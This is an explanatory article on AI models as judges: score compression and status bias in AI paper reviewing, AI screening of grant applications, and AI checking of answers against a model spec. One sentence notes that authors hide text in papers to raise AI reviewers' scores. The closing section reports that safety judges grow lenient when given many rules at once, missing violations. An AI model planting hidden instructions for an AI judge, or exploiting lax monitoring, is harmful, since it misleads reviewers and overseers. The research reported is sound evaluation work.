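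Zhu and colleagues also report that the AI judge gave 479 of the 500 rejected ICLR papers a score of at least 5, which they treat as acceptable. They derived this cut-off from the human scores of accepted papers. But the AI judge scored only 3% of all papers below 5, so the result mostly reflects applying a human cut-off to AI scores.

Compression can also look like favouritism when two groups of papers differ in quality. By the line above, papers with a human average of 4 gain 2.1 points and papers with an average of 5 gain 1.4, even if the judge treats both groups alike. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found an example in reviews that people wrote with AI help. These reviews were 0.25 points more generous than other reviews to papers written without much AI help, and 0.63 points more generous to AI-assisted papers. The AI-assisted papers were weaker on average,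 and the AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, so the difference need not be self-preference.

### Noise in the human scores

As with the essay marks, errors in the human scores also flatten the slope. If these errors are random, a judge that measures quality exactly has a slope of

quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance of one reviewer / number of reviewers)

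If both variances are 2, the perfect judge has a slope of 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5 when compared with a single reviewer and 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8 when compared with the average of four.

Human reviewing is noisy. Zhu and colleagues cite a NeurIPS experiment in which one committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that another accepted. But for noise alone to reduce the slope to 0.3 with four reviewers, the noise variance of one reviewer would have to be more than nine times the quality variance, and two reviewers' scores for the same paper would then have a correlation of only about 0.1.

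Sharma and colleagues used a better comparison that does not require estimating the noise. They set aside one human review of each paper, grouped the papers by that review's score, and compared the AI scores in each group with those of the other human reviewers. Noise in the review they set aside shrinks the differences between groups in both sets of scores, so any further compression in the AI scores comes from the AI judge. They still found severe compression in reviews written entirely by AI.

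### Newer models

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) gave three newer models 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected 100, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks, which it gives to only a small share of papers. Reviewers could give even-numbered scores from 0 to 10. The table shows median scores, calculated after averaging the human scores for each paper.

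| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini scored all three groups too high: rejected papers, posters and talks. GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ reliably from the human reviewers on rejected papers and posters, but scored the talks too low. Their scores were compressed because they underrated the best papers, whereas GPT-5-mini's were compressed mainly because it overrated weak ones. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude never gave a 0 or a 10.

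None of them reliably scored talks higher than posters either, though this comparison favours the human reviewers. The conference had their scores when it chose the talks, so those scores were bound to separate talks from posters better than any outsider's, human or AI. The published test statistics also seem to come from about half as many papers as the study describes, and a smaller sample makes a modest difference easier to miss.

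The average bias can now go in either direction, as it does for essays. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the GPT-5-mini study by much of the same team, tested 12 models on 898 papers. Llama 3.3 70B's scores were 1.5 to 2.4 points too high, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4's were about half a point too low on papers from two years of ICLR. Overall, the models still overrated the weaker submissions.

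*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) measures score compression by comparing the average scores of accepted and rejected ICLR 2026 papers. The gap was 1.53 points for human reviewers and 0.87 for GPT, while the Llama and Qwen models gave both groups almost the same scores. Part of the human gap arises because the human scores influenced the acceptance decisions.

Some measures of agreement can favor a judge whose scores cluster near the average. *Style over Substance?* (2026) converts scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and defines alignment as 1 minus the absolute difference between a reviewer's score and the average score from the paper's other human reviewers. On 504 ICLR 2026 papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882, compared with 0.835 for a held-out human. But if the human averages had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on the original 10-point range, a judge that gave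 every paper the same overall average score would typically be off by about 1 point. Its alignment would be about 0.90, even though its scores would not distinguish any paper from another.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was better at telling accepted papers from rejected ones than a judge that gave every paper the same score would be. If we pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, there is a 71% chance that Claude scored the accepted one higher, counting ties as half. The same-score judge would get 50%.

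### Why the scores bunch together

Some compression of scores may be a sensible response to uncertainty. A judge that cannot tell how good a paper is will have a lower mean squared error if it stays near the average than if it guesses at extremes. Its scores will then vary less than the quality of the papers does.

AI judges may also overlook faults that people penalise. In the GPT-5-mini study, unclear presentation made up 24% of the weaknesses listed by human reviewers but only 5% of those listed by the model. Li and colleagues found the same tendency in nearly all of the 12 models they studied. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models can interpret badly written text more easily than people can. If so, models would overrate papers that people mark down for being hard to read.

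A model may also be biased toward certain numbers, whatever it is scoring. If the bias raises the probability of a 6 on every paper, papers that deserve a 5 or a 7 will often get a 6.

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, published a method in August 2026 that measures this preference without any human scores. They ask the model for a random number within the range of the marking scale, using ten differently worded requests, and average the probabilities it gives to each number. A model without a preference would give all the numbers the same probability. They then adjust the probabilities when the model scores a real item:

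adjusted probability ∝ original probability × (equal share / random-number probability)^λ

The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The setting λ controls the strength of the correction, and Asato and colleagues choose it using items with human scores.

Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5, so the equal share is 0.2. When asked for a random number, the model gives 4 a probability of 0.5 and 3 a probability of 0.1. It then scores a text, giving 4 a probability of 0.6 and 3 a probability of 0.4, for an average of 3.6. With λ = 1, the correction multiplies the probability of 4 by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and that of 3 by 0.2/0.1 = 2. This gives 0.24 and 0.80, which rescale to 0.23 and 0.77, and the average falls to 3.23. With λ = 0.5 it falls only to 3.40.

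Asato and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It worked best when the request for a random number came after the scoring instructions, because the models' preferred numbers changed with the task. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores for this version.

| Task | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.13 | 0.14 |
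| Coherence of summaries | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The gain on sentence similarity came mostly from Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. For the other four models, the average correlation rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. An older method, which measures the model's bias by giving it an input with no content, such as "N/A", did better on two of the four tasks.

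The failure on helpfulness shows that bunching can have other causes. On a scale from 0 to 4, most of the models gave most answers a 3, although the most common human score was 4. The models had shown little tendency to pick 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. They didn't usually pick middling numbers when asked for a random number without a scoring task either. Llama and Prometheus tended towards the highest number, Gemma towards both ends of the range, and Qwen and Mistral towards 1.

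Number preference could therefore plausibly contribute to compression in paper reviews, but this is unproven because Asato and colleagues did not test any reviews. Their method also requires the probability of every possible mark, which some commercial services do not provide.

### Changing only the authors' institution

Papers from famous universities may get higher scores because they are better, so a difference in average scores does not prove bias. A counterfactual test avoids this problem by giving the AI judge the same paper with different universities listed on it.

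*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) ran this test with nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. It attributed each paper to eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities, using a male and a female name for each, and compared every score from the highly ranked group with every score from the lower-ranked group. The table shows how often each group scored higher for accepted papers.

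| Model | Highly ranked higher | Lower-ranked higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, probability-weighted mean | 56.8% | 27.7% | 15.5% |

All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities. Some of those universities' wins are accidental, because any small change in a prompt can move a score. The number of wins for lower-ranked universities gives a rough idea of how many. For GPT-4o mini, highly ranked universities won about 9 percentage points more often than lower-ranked ones.

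Llama 3.1 70B looks almost neutral when it gives whole marks, but much less so when the mark is the probability-weighted mean of the possible marks. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this hidden bias. The weighted means show a consistent direction, but a difference of 0.01 points is enough to count as a win, so the 56.8% win rate does not measure how large the bias is. Whole marks can hide such small differences in most cases, but they can also turn one into a full point when a paper is close to the boundary between two marks.

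The effect on decisions was larger for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. It placed 21.4% of the papers the conference had rejected above the acceptance threshold when they came from a highly ranked university, and 17.5% when they came from a lower-ranked one. It placed 3.2% and 7.9% of the accepted papers below the threshold, respectively. The university therefore made a difference of about four in every hundred rejected papers and five in every hundred accepted ones.

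Other signs of status affected scores. All nine models more often gave the higher score to an author with 100 publications at top venues than to one with none, and nearly all favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate. The effects of gender were smaller and varied in direction.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an author's university affected a paper's score. GPT-4o-mini judged ten papers from the journal PNAS under 40 invented names at four universities: Harvard, Stanford, and two far less prestigious universities in the same states, Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus. They repeated each combination of name, university and paper 50 times, which gave 40 × 4 × 10 × 50 = 80,000 responses to each of five prompts. They also collected 2,500 responses in which no author was named.

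Affiliation with one of the less prestigious universities lowered a paper's quality score by 1.0% when the model acted as an editor and by 0.6% when it acted as a reviewer. For a paper that would otherwise score 80 out of 100, those reductions are 0.8 and 0.5 points. Such affiliations also raised the share of recommendations to reject by 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 6.7%, though this result was only just statistically significant.

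The many repeats make these estimates precise for the ten papers tested, but don't show how the effect varies among other papers. All ten had already passed peer review at a selective journal, so few were likely to be near the line between acceptance and rejection, where Howell and colleagues expect status to matter more. Both studies also used models that are now old, and a current model's bias could be larger or smaller.

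Removing the authors' names and universities before the AI judge sees the paper is a more reliable remedy than telling the model to ignore them, but it can fail when a paper has already circulated. Without internet access, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten PNAS papers, and Howell and colleagues had to alter titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

Authors can also hide text in a paper to bias an AI judge. Zhu and colleagues found that this can raise scores, so a conference that uses AI judges needs to check submissions for hidden text.

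### One AI review for every paper

AAAI, a large general AI conference, added AI reviews to its selection process for 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. An OpenAI model examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages, then wrote a review, criticised it and revised it. All the reviews were finished in less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

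These reviews contained no scores. AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* states that they would also give no ratings or recommendations, and that people would make all decisions. The pilot therefore offers no evidence about score compression or leniency. The model saw only an anonymous version of each paper, which reduces the risk of bias from the authors' names or universities.

The organisers invited authors, reviewers and senior committee members to a voluntary survey and received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 were about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. Of those who assessed an AI review, 53.9% found it useful and 20.2% did not. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. But they found AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical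 errors of their own. In written comments, respondents most often complained about poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance.

Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

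Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on papers from the previous year's conference. They had a language model plant one weakness at a time, such as an error in a proof or an unsupported claim, and a second AI judge checked whether the resulting review identified it. The table compares the full system with a single prompt asking for a review.

| Type of weakness | Number planted | Single prompt | Full system |
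|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The stage that looked only at significance caught 53% of those weaknesses, but the final review left some of them out. Splitting the task into stages clearly helped, but the test counts only the planted weaknesses that the system found and ignores unjustified criticisms, so a system that criticised everything would score very well. The survey responses about minor issues suggest that this matters. The weaknesses that a language model plants may also be easier for another model to find than those that authors leave in by accident.

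Neither the survey nor the benchmark measured bias. A review can be useful and still be part of a biased set. Suppose the system lists six real faults in every paper from one field and only three in equally flawed papers from another. Each author gets accurate advice and may well call it useful, but the first field looks worse to the committee. No author or reviewer could notice this, because they see only a few reviews. People who share the AI's preferences would also have no reason to complain. In addition, those who chose to answer the survey may not be typical.

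AAAI's main safeguard was to have senior committee members inspect the reviews and flag statements that indicated bias. This could catch a prejudiced remark, but not a difference in strictness that shows up only across hundreds of reviews. To look for such a difference, the organisers could change one irrelevant feature of a paper, run the system on both versions several times, and compare the number and severity of the faults it lists.

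## Screening grant applications

Funders want help with screening because applications have grown faster than the supply of people to review them. Applications to 12 funders rose 57% between the launch of ChatGPT and late 2025, according to *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding* by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how research is funded. AI makes applications quicker to write, but *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) points out that tighter budgets also leave more researchers competing for fewer grants. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the government's research funding, have nearly doubled since 2017 and the success rate has fallen from 36% to 19%.

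Screening decides which applications get a full review. Reviewers can still reject a weak application that an AI judge lets through, but nobody corrects the mistake if it removes a strong one. The judge's general leniency therefore matters less than how it ranks the applications and where the funder sets the cutoff.

### Six models and 2,267 applications

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six open models score 2,267 applications from four 2023 UKRI funding calls, two from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and two from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). Reviewers had scored each application from 1 to 6, and panel members had then scored the shortlisted ones from 0 to 10. Because the applications were confidential, the models had to run in a secure environment without internet access,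 which ruled out commercial services. The largest models had 32 billion parameters.

Most of the models scored each application ten times, using a short and a long version of the instructions with five wordings of the request for each. Google's Gemma 3 27B did best overall when Thelwall and colleagues averaged all ten scores. Its correlation with the average reviewer score rose only from 0.24 with five scores to 0.26 with ten, so averaging more scores would probably not have helped much.

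The table compares the model's rank correlations with those of a human in the same role. The two estimates are calculated from the correlations between individuals, assuming three people contribute to each average.

| Rank correlation with | Gemma 3 27B | Another reviewer or panellist |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| The average of the reviewers | 0.26 | 0.34 (estimate) |
| One panellist | 0.14 | 0.38 |
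| The average of the panellists | 0.17 | 0.50 (estimate) |

Thelwall and colleagues note that the AI judge's 0.26 is higher than the 0.24 between individual reviewers. This is the unfair comparison described in the first section. If two reviewers have a correlation of ρ, the correlation of one reviewer with the average of k others is

ρ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

With ρ = 0.24 and k = 3, this gives 0.34, so the AI judge does somewhat worse than a reviewer on either comparison.

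Thelwall and colleagues suggest that an AI judge could replace one reviewer, and their figures can be used to estimate roughly how much accuracy would be lost. If the standard is the average score from a very large number of reviewers, one reviewer's correlation with it would be about √0.24 = 0.49. The AI judge's would be about 0.19/0.49, or 0.38 using unrounded figures. Three reviewers together would reach 0.70 and two would reach 0.62. Two reviewers and the AI judge would reach 0.67 if the funder weights each by its accuracy and their errors are independent. On these assumptions, the AI judge adds about half as much information as a reviewer does.

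The gap between the AI judge and the panellists is much wider, but part of it comes from the procedure. Panellists read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so they had information in common that the AI judge lacked. They also scored only applications that had already done well with reviewers, and similar applications are harder to rank.

The AI judge also received only the sections on each project's vision and approach, not those on the team, budget, ethics or data management, which reviewers assessed too. Thelwall and colleagues therefore regard their correlations as conservative. This is plausible, but more text does not always help. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) tested several models on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts when it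 received only titles and summaries, and 0.24 with the full text. With so few applications, this difference could be due to chance.

The Swedish study also found that the models' assessments correlated more strongly with each other (0.34 on average) than with the experts' (0.22). The models seem to share preferences that the experts do not, and averaging several models would not remove them.

### Putting AI scores on the reviewers' scale

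Gemma 3 27B's scores were higher than the reviewers' on all four calls. They were also much less spread out, which is the score compression described in the section on reviewing research papers. In the first EPSRC call, its scores had a mean of 4.70 and a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 4.37 and 0.82 for the reviewers' average scores. There are two common ways to convert one scale to the other, and they serve different purposes.

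The first matches the scales, so that the converted scores have the same mean and spread as the reviewers' scores:

matched score = human mean + (human SD / AI SD) × (AI score − AI mean)

The second predicts what the reviewers would say, and multiplies the stretch by the correlation r:

predicted score = human mean + r × (human SD / AI SD) × (AI score − AI mean)

For example, an application with an AI score of 5.0 is 0.30 above the AI mean. Matching gives 4.37 + (0.82/0.29) × 0.30 = 5.22. Prediction with a correlation of 0.26 gives 4.37 + 0.26 × (0.82/0.29) × 0.30 = 4.59.

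The matched score shows where the application stands among the others, but it is a poor forecast because applications with a matched score of 5.22 would average only about 4.59 from reviewers. The predicted score is a better forecast, but still very uncertain. The reviewers' scores would vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.82 × √(1 − 0.26²) = 0.79, barely less than the 0.82 without the AI score.

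The choice matters if a funder has a fixed threshold. If it rejects everything below 4 and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, about 33% of applications would be rejected on the reviewers' scores. Only 1% would be rejected on the raw AI scores, 4% on the predicted scores and 33% on the matched scores.

Neither conversion changes the ranking, because both are increasing linear functions of the AI scores. If a funder has fixed the number of applications it will review, it will remove the same ones whether it uses raw, matched or predicted scores. Rescaling can make AI scores easier to combine with human ones, but it does not make the AI judge any better at telling applications apart.

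The exception is a ranking that mixes groups with different errors. The table shows mean scores for the four calls.

| Call | Applications | Reviewers | Gemma 3 27B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 4.37 | 4.70 | +0.33 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 4.34 | 4.73 | +0.39 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 4.27 | 4.61 | +0.34 |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 4.09 | 4.86 | +0.77 |

Of the four calls, the second ESRC call had the lowest average score from reviewers and the highest from the AI judge. If a funder ranked all four calls together by the AI judge's scores, that call's applications would gain an advantage that reviewers would not have given them. Rescaling each call's scores separately removes this advantage and changes the combined ranking. The cause could be the file format, because only this call's applications arrived as plain text. Applications to the other three arrived as PDFs, which a program then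 converted.

### What a cut-off loses

Thelwall and colleagues estimate that, if the reviewers' average scores are correct, the AI judge would pick the better of two applications 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the call. Guessing would give 50%. These percentages are more intuitive than the correlation of 0.26, which doesn't show how many good applications a funder would lose.

We can estimate the loss from a cut-off by assuming that AI scores and reviewers' scores follow a joint normal distribution. If both are measured in standard deviations from their means, an application's expected AI score is r times its reviewers' score, where r is the correlation between the two. The top tenth of applications by reviewers' score average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With r = 0.26, their AI scores average only 0.26 × 1.75 = 0.46 standard deviations above the mean. Individual AI scores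 vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.97, so many of these applications fall in the AI judge's bottom half.

The next table gives the share of the best tenth of applications that a funder would lose under this model. The figures are illustrative, not measured. The last two columns use the estimated correlations with a very large panel of reviewers, because some applications reach a small panel's top tenth by luck.

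| Share of applications rejected | At random | AI judge, actual reviewers (0.26) | AI judge, very large panel (0.38) | One reviewer, very large panel (0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 25% | 25% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 32% | 24% | 17% |

Rejecting the half of applications that the AI judge ranked lowest would therefore lose about a third of the reviewers' top tenth. In the first EPSRC call, that is about 17 of the top 52 applications. About 42% of the rejected applications would be from the reviewers' top half. A single human reviewer who rejected half the applications would also make serious mistakes, though fewer.

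Making a smaller cut, such as rejecting only a tenth of applications, is much safer. It loses only about 4% of the best ones, though it also saves much less work. Even then, a low score is far from proof that an application is hopeless. With a correlation of 0.26, an application that scores higher than only 5% of the others still has about a 4% chance of being in the reviewers' top tenth, compared with 10% for an application picked at random.

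### Keyword lists against a language model

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compares two screening methods on 959 proposals to a national programme in India. A screening committee had sent 323 to peer review and rejected the other 636. The programme favoured policy research over technology development, so screening depended more on a proposal's fit with the programme than on its quality.

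One method searched proposals for words from hand-made lists that reflected the programme's priorities. The other used a language model to assess whether each proposal's objectives fitted the programme's themes, and automatically excluded proposals containing certain phrases.

| Method | Selected proposals it kept (sensitivity) | Rejected proposals it removed (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword lists | 255 of 323 (79%) | 521 of 636 (82%) |
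| Language model | 148 of 323 (46%) | 540 of 636 (85%) |

The language model would have removed 175 proposals that the committee wanted reviewed, compared with 68 for the keyword lists. Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that sensitivity should be the main criterion for screening, because later reviewers can remove a weak proposal but never see one that the screen has excluded.

The language model's stricter setting can't explain much of the gap in sensitivity, because it removed only slightly more of the rejected proposals than the keyword lists did. If each method's underlying scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, loosening the language model until its specificity matched that of the keyword lists would raise its sensitivity only from 46% to about 51%.

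The result still doesn't show that keywords are better than language models in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues do not name the model, and the automatic exclusions may have caused some of its mistakes. The keyword lists also contained expert knowledge about this programme, and the language model might have done better if its prompt had included that knowledge. The study does show that a funder should test a cheap and transparent method alongside an AI judge. If someone complains about a keyword screen's decision, staff can look up the word that determined it.

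### Two people before a rejection

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona has used AI to screen applications for biomedical grants. *When AI rejects your grant proposal* describes the system, which uses three algorithms trained on past applications to identify new ones with little chance of success. Unlike a general chatbot given a rubric, this system learns what the foundation's reviewers liked before, so it can also learn their biases and may underrate kinds of research that the foundation has rarely funded.

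According to Sandström and Thelwall, who describe the system as a use of large language models, two experts quickly read each application the AI has flagged. The foundation rejects the application only if both experts also consider it weak. Otherwise it goes to full review, where three experts assess it in detail.

In one round with 714 applications, the AI flagged 122 and the readers reinstated 46 of them. The foundation rejected the remaining 76 and sent 638 to peer review, then funded 34 of those. Without the readers, the AI would have removed 17% of applications instead of 11%. The readers overruled it on more than a third of the flagged applications, even though they may have been inclined to defer to it (see the section on deciding with an AI's assessment in view).

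The saving was modest because rejecting 76 applications avoided 76 × 3 = 228 detailed reviews, but checking the 122 took 244 quick ones. The time saved therefore depends on how much faster a quick reading is than a detailed review. Sandström and Thelwall likewise report only a small reduction in the number of reviews.

A member of the foundation's staff said it was removing proposals with "no chance of being finally selected". The round's results cannot confirm this, because the rejected applications never had a full review. The foundation could test the claim by sending some of them to full review without telling the reviewers which ones. Comparing review scores would be much more informative than looking only at funding decisions, because every reviewed application gets a score but only about 5% are funded. Even if all 76 rejected applications had been reviewed and none had won a grant,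 the foundation could only have concluded that the success rate for such applications was probably below 4%.

### The CRANE call

CRANE, a UKRI-funded network for cyber security research, allowed AI a much larger role. In June 2026, it invited applications for about £580,000 in total, with up to £50,000 for each project. The network told applicants in its call document (CRANE, 2026) that it might use AI tools in the "initial assessment of proposals", but that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and panel members would make the final ranking decisions.

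*AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 25 September 2026) reported that AI had removed half the applications before any human read them. After a backlash from academics, CRANE agreed to reassess every application (*Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, Times Higher Education, 5 October 2026). Under the original timetable, results were due by 11 September and the first projects were due to start from October.

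The call document's safeguards, reviewer accountability and panel ranking, did not protect the applicants whom the AI rejected, because their applications never reached a reviewer or the panel. Applicants can know what they are agreeing to only if the call document states whether AI can reject an application by itself.

If the AI ranked the applications about as well as Gemma 3 27B ranked the UKRI ones, the earlier calculation suggests that it removed about a third of those that reviewers would have placed in their top tenth. A stronger model with the full applications might have done better. The reassessment gives CRANE an unusual chance to check how many good applications the AI removed, because people will now score both those it kept and those it rejected. The comparison would be fairest if the new reviewers did not know which applications the AI had rejected.

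Using AI could be justified for grants of this size. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that funders might accept AI decisions where expert time would cost too much relative to the grant, or where they would otherwise choose at random. Some funders already use a partial lottery among applications that pass a quality threshold. An AI judge that picks the better application 58% of the time would choose better projects on average than a lottery.

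But a lottery has no bias. An applicant who loses one draw has the same chance in the next, whereas an AI judge that underrates a certain kind of proposal will do so every time. If several funders use similar models, all of them could reject the same applicants. Thelwall and colleagues also warn that applicants may tailor their proposals to the AI, and that a field could suffer if AI decisions shape its research too strongly. A funder could limit these harms by using AI scores only to adjust the odds in a lottery, so that no application is certain to fail.

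### Planting faults in applications

Most funders cannot run a study with 2,267 applications, and the correlations above depend on noisy human scores. Thorne and colleagues tested AI reviews without a large sample or human scores. They took six real EPSRC applications from one university's computer science department, added one fault at a time and checked whether an AI review criticised the fault.

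Planting a fault in an application is the reverse of the counterfactual test in the first section, because the fault makes the application worse and should change the review. The counterfactual test checks for bias and the planted fault checks for insensitivity, and an AI judge can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a judge that gives every application a 5 would pass any test for bias towards famous universities, but its score wouldn't change when a fault was planted.

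Thorne and colleagues devised 42 kinds of fault in six categories and applied them across the six applications. They inflated budgets, compressed timetables, removed key staff, deleted explanations of acronyms and replaced relevant partners with irrelevant ones. For the alignment category, they changed the funding call so that the application no longer fitted it.

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, then reviewed the altered applications in three ways. It read the whole application with one prompt, reviewed four groups of sections separately, and acted as a "council" of five characters. The characters, who included a methodological sceptic and a cost analyst, wrote separate reviews and ranked each other's before a chair combined them.

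Three other models judged whether each review had found the fault. A review got full credit only if it criticised the fault or an obvious consequence, and half credit in ambiguous cases. Thorne and colleagues checked 50 of these verdicts by hand, and two of the three models matched the human verdict on all 50. The table shows the average credit, calculated from their counts.

| Type of fault | One prompt | By section | Council |
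|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Team's competence | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |

Overall, the reviews detected 21.2% of the faults. Reviewing by section worked best. The council cost much more than a single prompt but did no better, and its five reviewers were not independent because one model played them all.

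The model almost never flagged unclear writing. It never flagged a change to acronyms or the removal of linking words, perhaps because it could infer the meaning from context. Poor presentation in research papers similarly had little effect on GPT-5-mini's assessments. Experienced EPSRC reviewers had told Thorne and colleagues that unexplained acronyms were a weakness, so the model's standards differ from theirs.

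The alignment results may overstate how well the model detects a poor fit, because the test altered the funding call rather than the application. Thorne and colleagues suggest that the model had probably seen many such calls in training and detected that the altered ones were unusual. It might be less able to detect when a real application fits a normal call badly.

When the reviews were rerun with one prompt to measure occasion noise, the scores for the same document had a standard deviation of about 0.89 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Only 14% of the variance in scores with that prompt came from differences between documents, compared with 50% for reviews by section and 11% for the council. By the usual formula for averages, averaging about six runs of the single prompt would match the reliability of one review by section.

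These figures come from six applications and one small model, so they don't show how well current AI judges perform. The AAAI conference's review system, which used a stronger model, found 64% of the faults planted in research papers. A funder would have to repeat the test with its own model and kinds of application, which is feasible because six applications were enough to produce thousands of reviews.

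The funder should also add a control for general criticism, which can inflate detection rates here as it could in AAAI's test. In a comparison with expert reviews of two of the applications, 48% of the points in the AI's section-by-section reviews were negative, compared with 17% of the points in the human reviews. The AI reviews often raised compliance issues, such as data protection, that the experts had not considered worth mentioning.

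To separate detection from general criticism, the funder can also have the AI judge review the original application and count how often the same complaint appears when the fault is absent. If a complaint about the budget appears in 39% of reviews with an inflated budget and in 20% of reviews without one, the fault caused the complaint in only about (0.39 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 24%, of the reviews that would otherwise not have included it. The funder can also compare the scores, because an AI judge may mention a fatal flaw without lowering the score, or lower the score as much for a missing acronym as for an impossible timetable. The first error fails to screen out the flawed application, and the second screens out the wrong ones.

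## Checking AI answers against a long list of rules

AI developers write rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, tells models to be warm and not to lie or encourage self-harm. People cannot check millions of answers against such a list, so developers have other models do it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a two-step system for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and a slower reasoning model reviews it. AI judges also supply rewards during training and score models in safety evaluations.

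A missed violation can let a harmful answer reach a user. In training, it rewards the model for giving such answers, and in an evaluation, it makes the model look safer than it is. False alarms block useful answers and can teach a model to refuse harmless requests.

### One rule alone and 57 together

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes an exhausted parent who asked a chatbot whether melatonin, a sleep aid, was safe for a 10-year-old. The parent wanted a yes or no, not a lecture about consulting doctors. The chatbot answered that melatonin was generally considered safe for short-term use, gave a typical dose and added that it would "probably try it for a few weeks".

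One rule in the Model Spec requires models to provide information without giving regulated advice, including medical advice. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, checked the answer against this rule alone and found a violation, because the answer gave a dose and a personal recommendation for a child. It then checked the same answer against 57 rules at once and found no violations.

The summary of Claude's reasoning on the full list shows that it took the rule into account. It considered whether the dose counted as medical advice, and noticed that the answer didn't suggest asking a paediatrician. It still concluded that there were no "major violations", although the prompt had asked whether the answer broke any rule.

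Liao and colleagues call this multi-rule inconsistency. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and four open models as judges on 500 exchanges, each consisting of a user's request and an AI's answer. The 57 rules were a simplified version of the Model Spec, with one line per rule. Each model checked every rule in a separate prompt, then all 57 in a single prompt that required a verdict on every rule. The researchers repeated each prompt five times.

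When the rules appeared together, the share of answers judged to break a rule changed significantly for 37 to 45 of the 57 rules, depending on the judge. Almost all of these changes were towards leniency. Many of the largest involved style rules, such as being concise or warm, but all six judges also became less likely to find violations of the rule against pursuing objectives other than those the model was given. Some of the most serious rules, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors, were barely tested because hardly any of the 500 answers came close to breaking them.

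To measure the overall effect, Liao and colleagues compared a judge's verdict on the whole list with the strictest of its verdicts on the individual rules. The two differed on roughly 10–30% of answers when the list had two rules and 40–80% when it had all 57.

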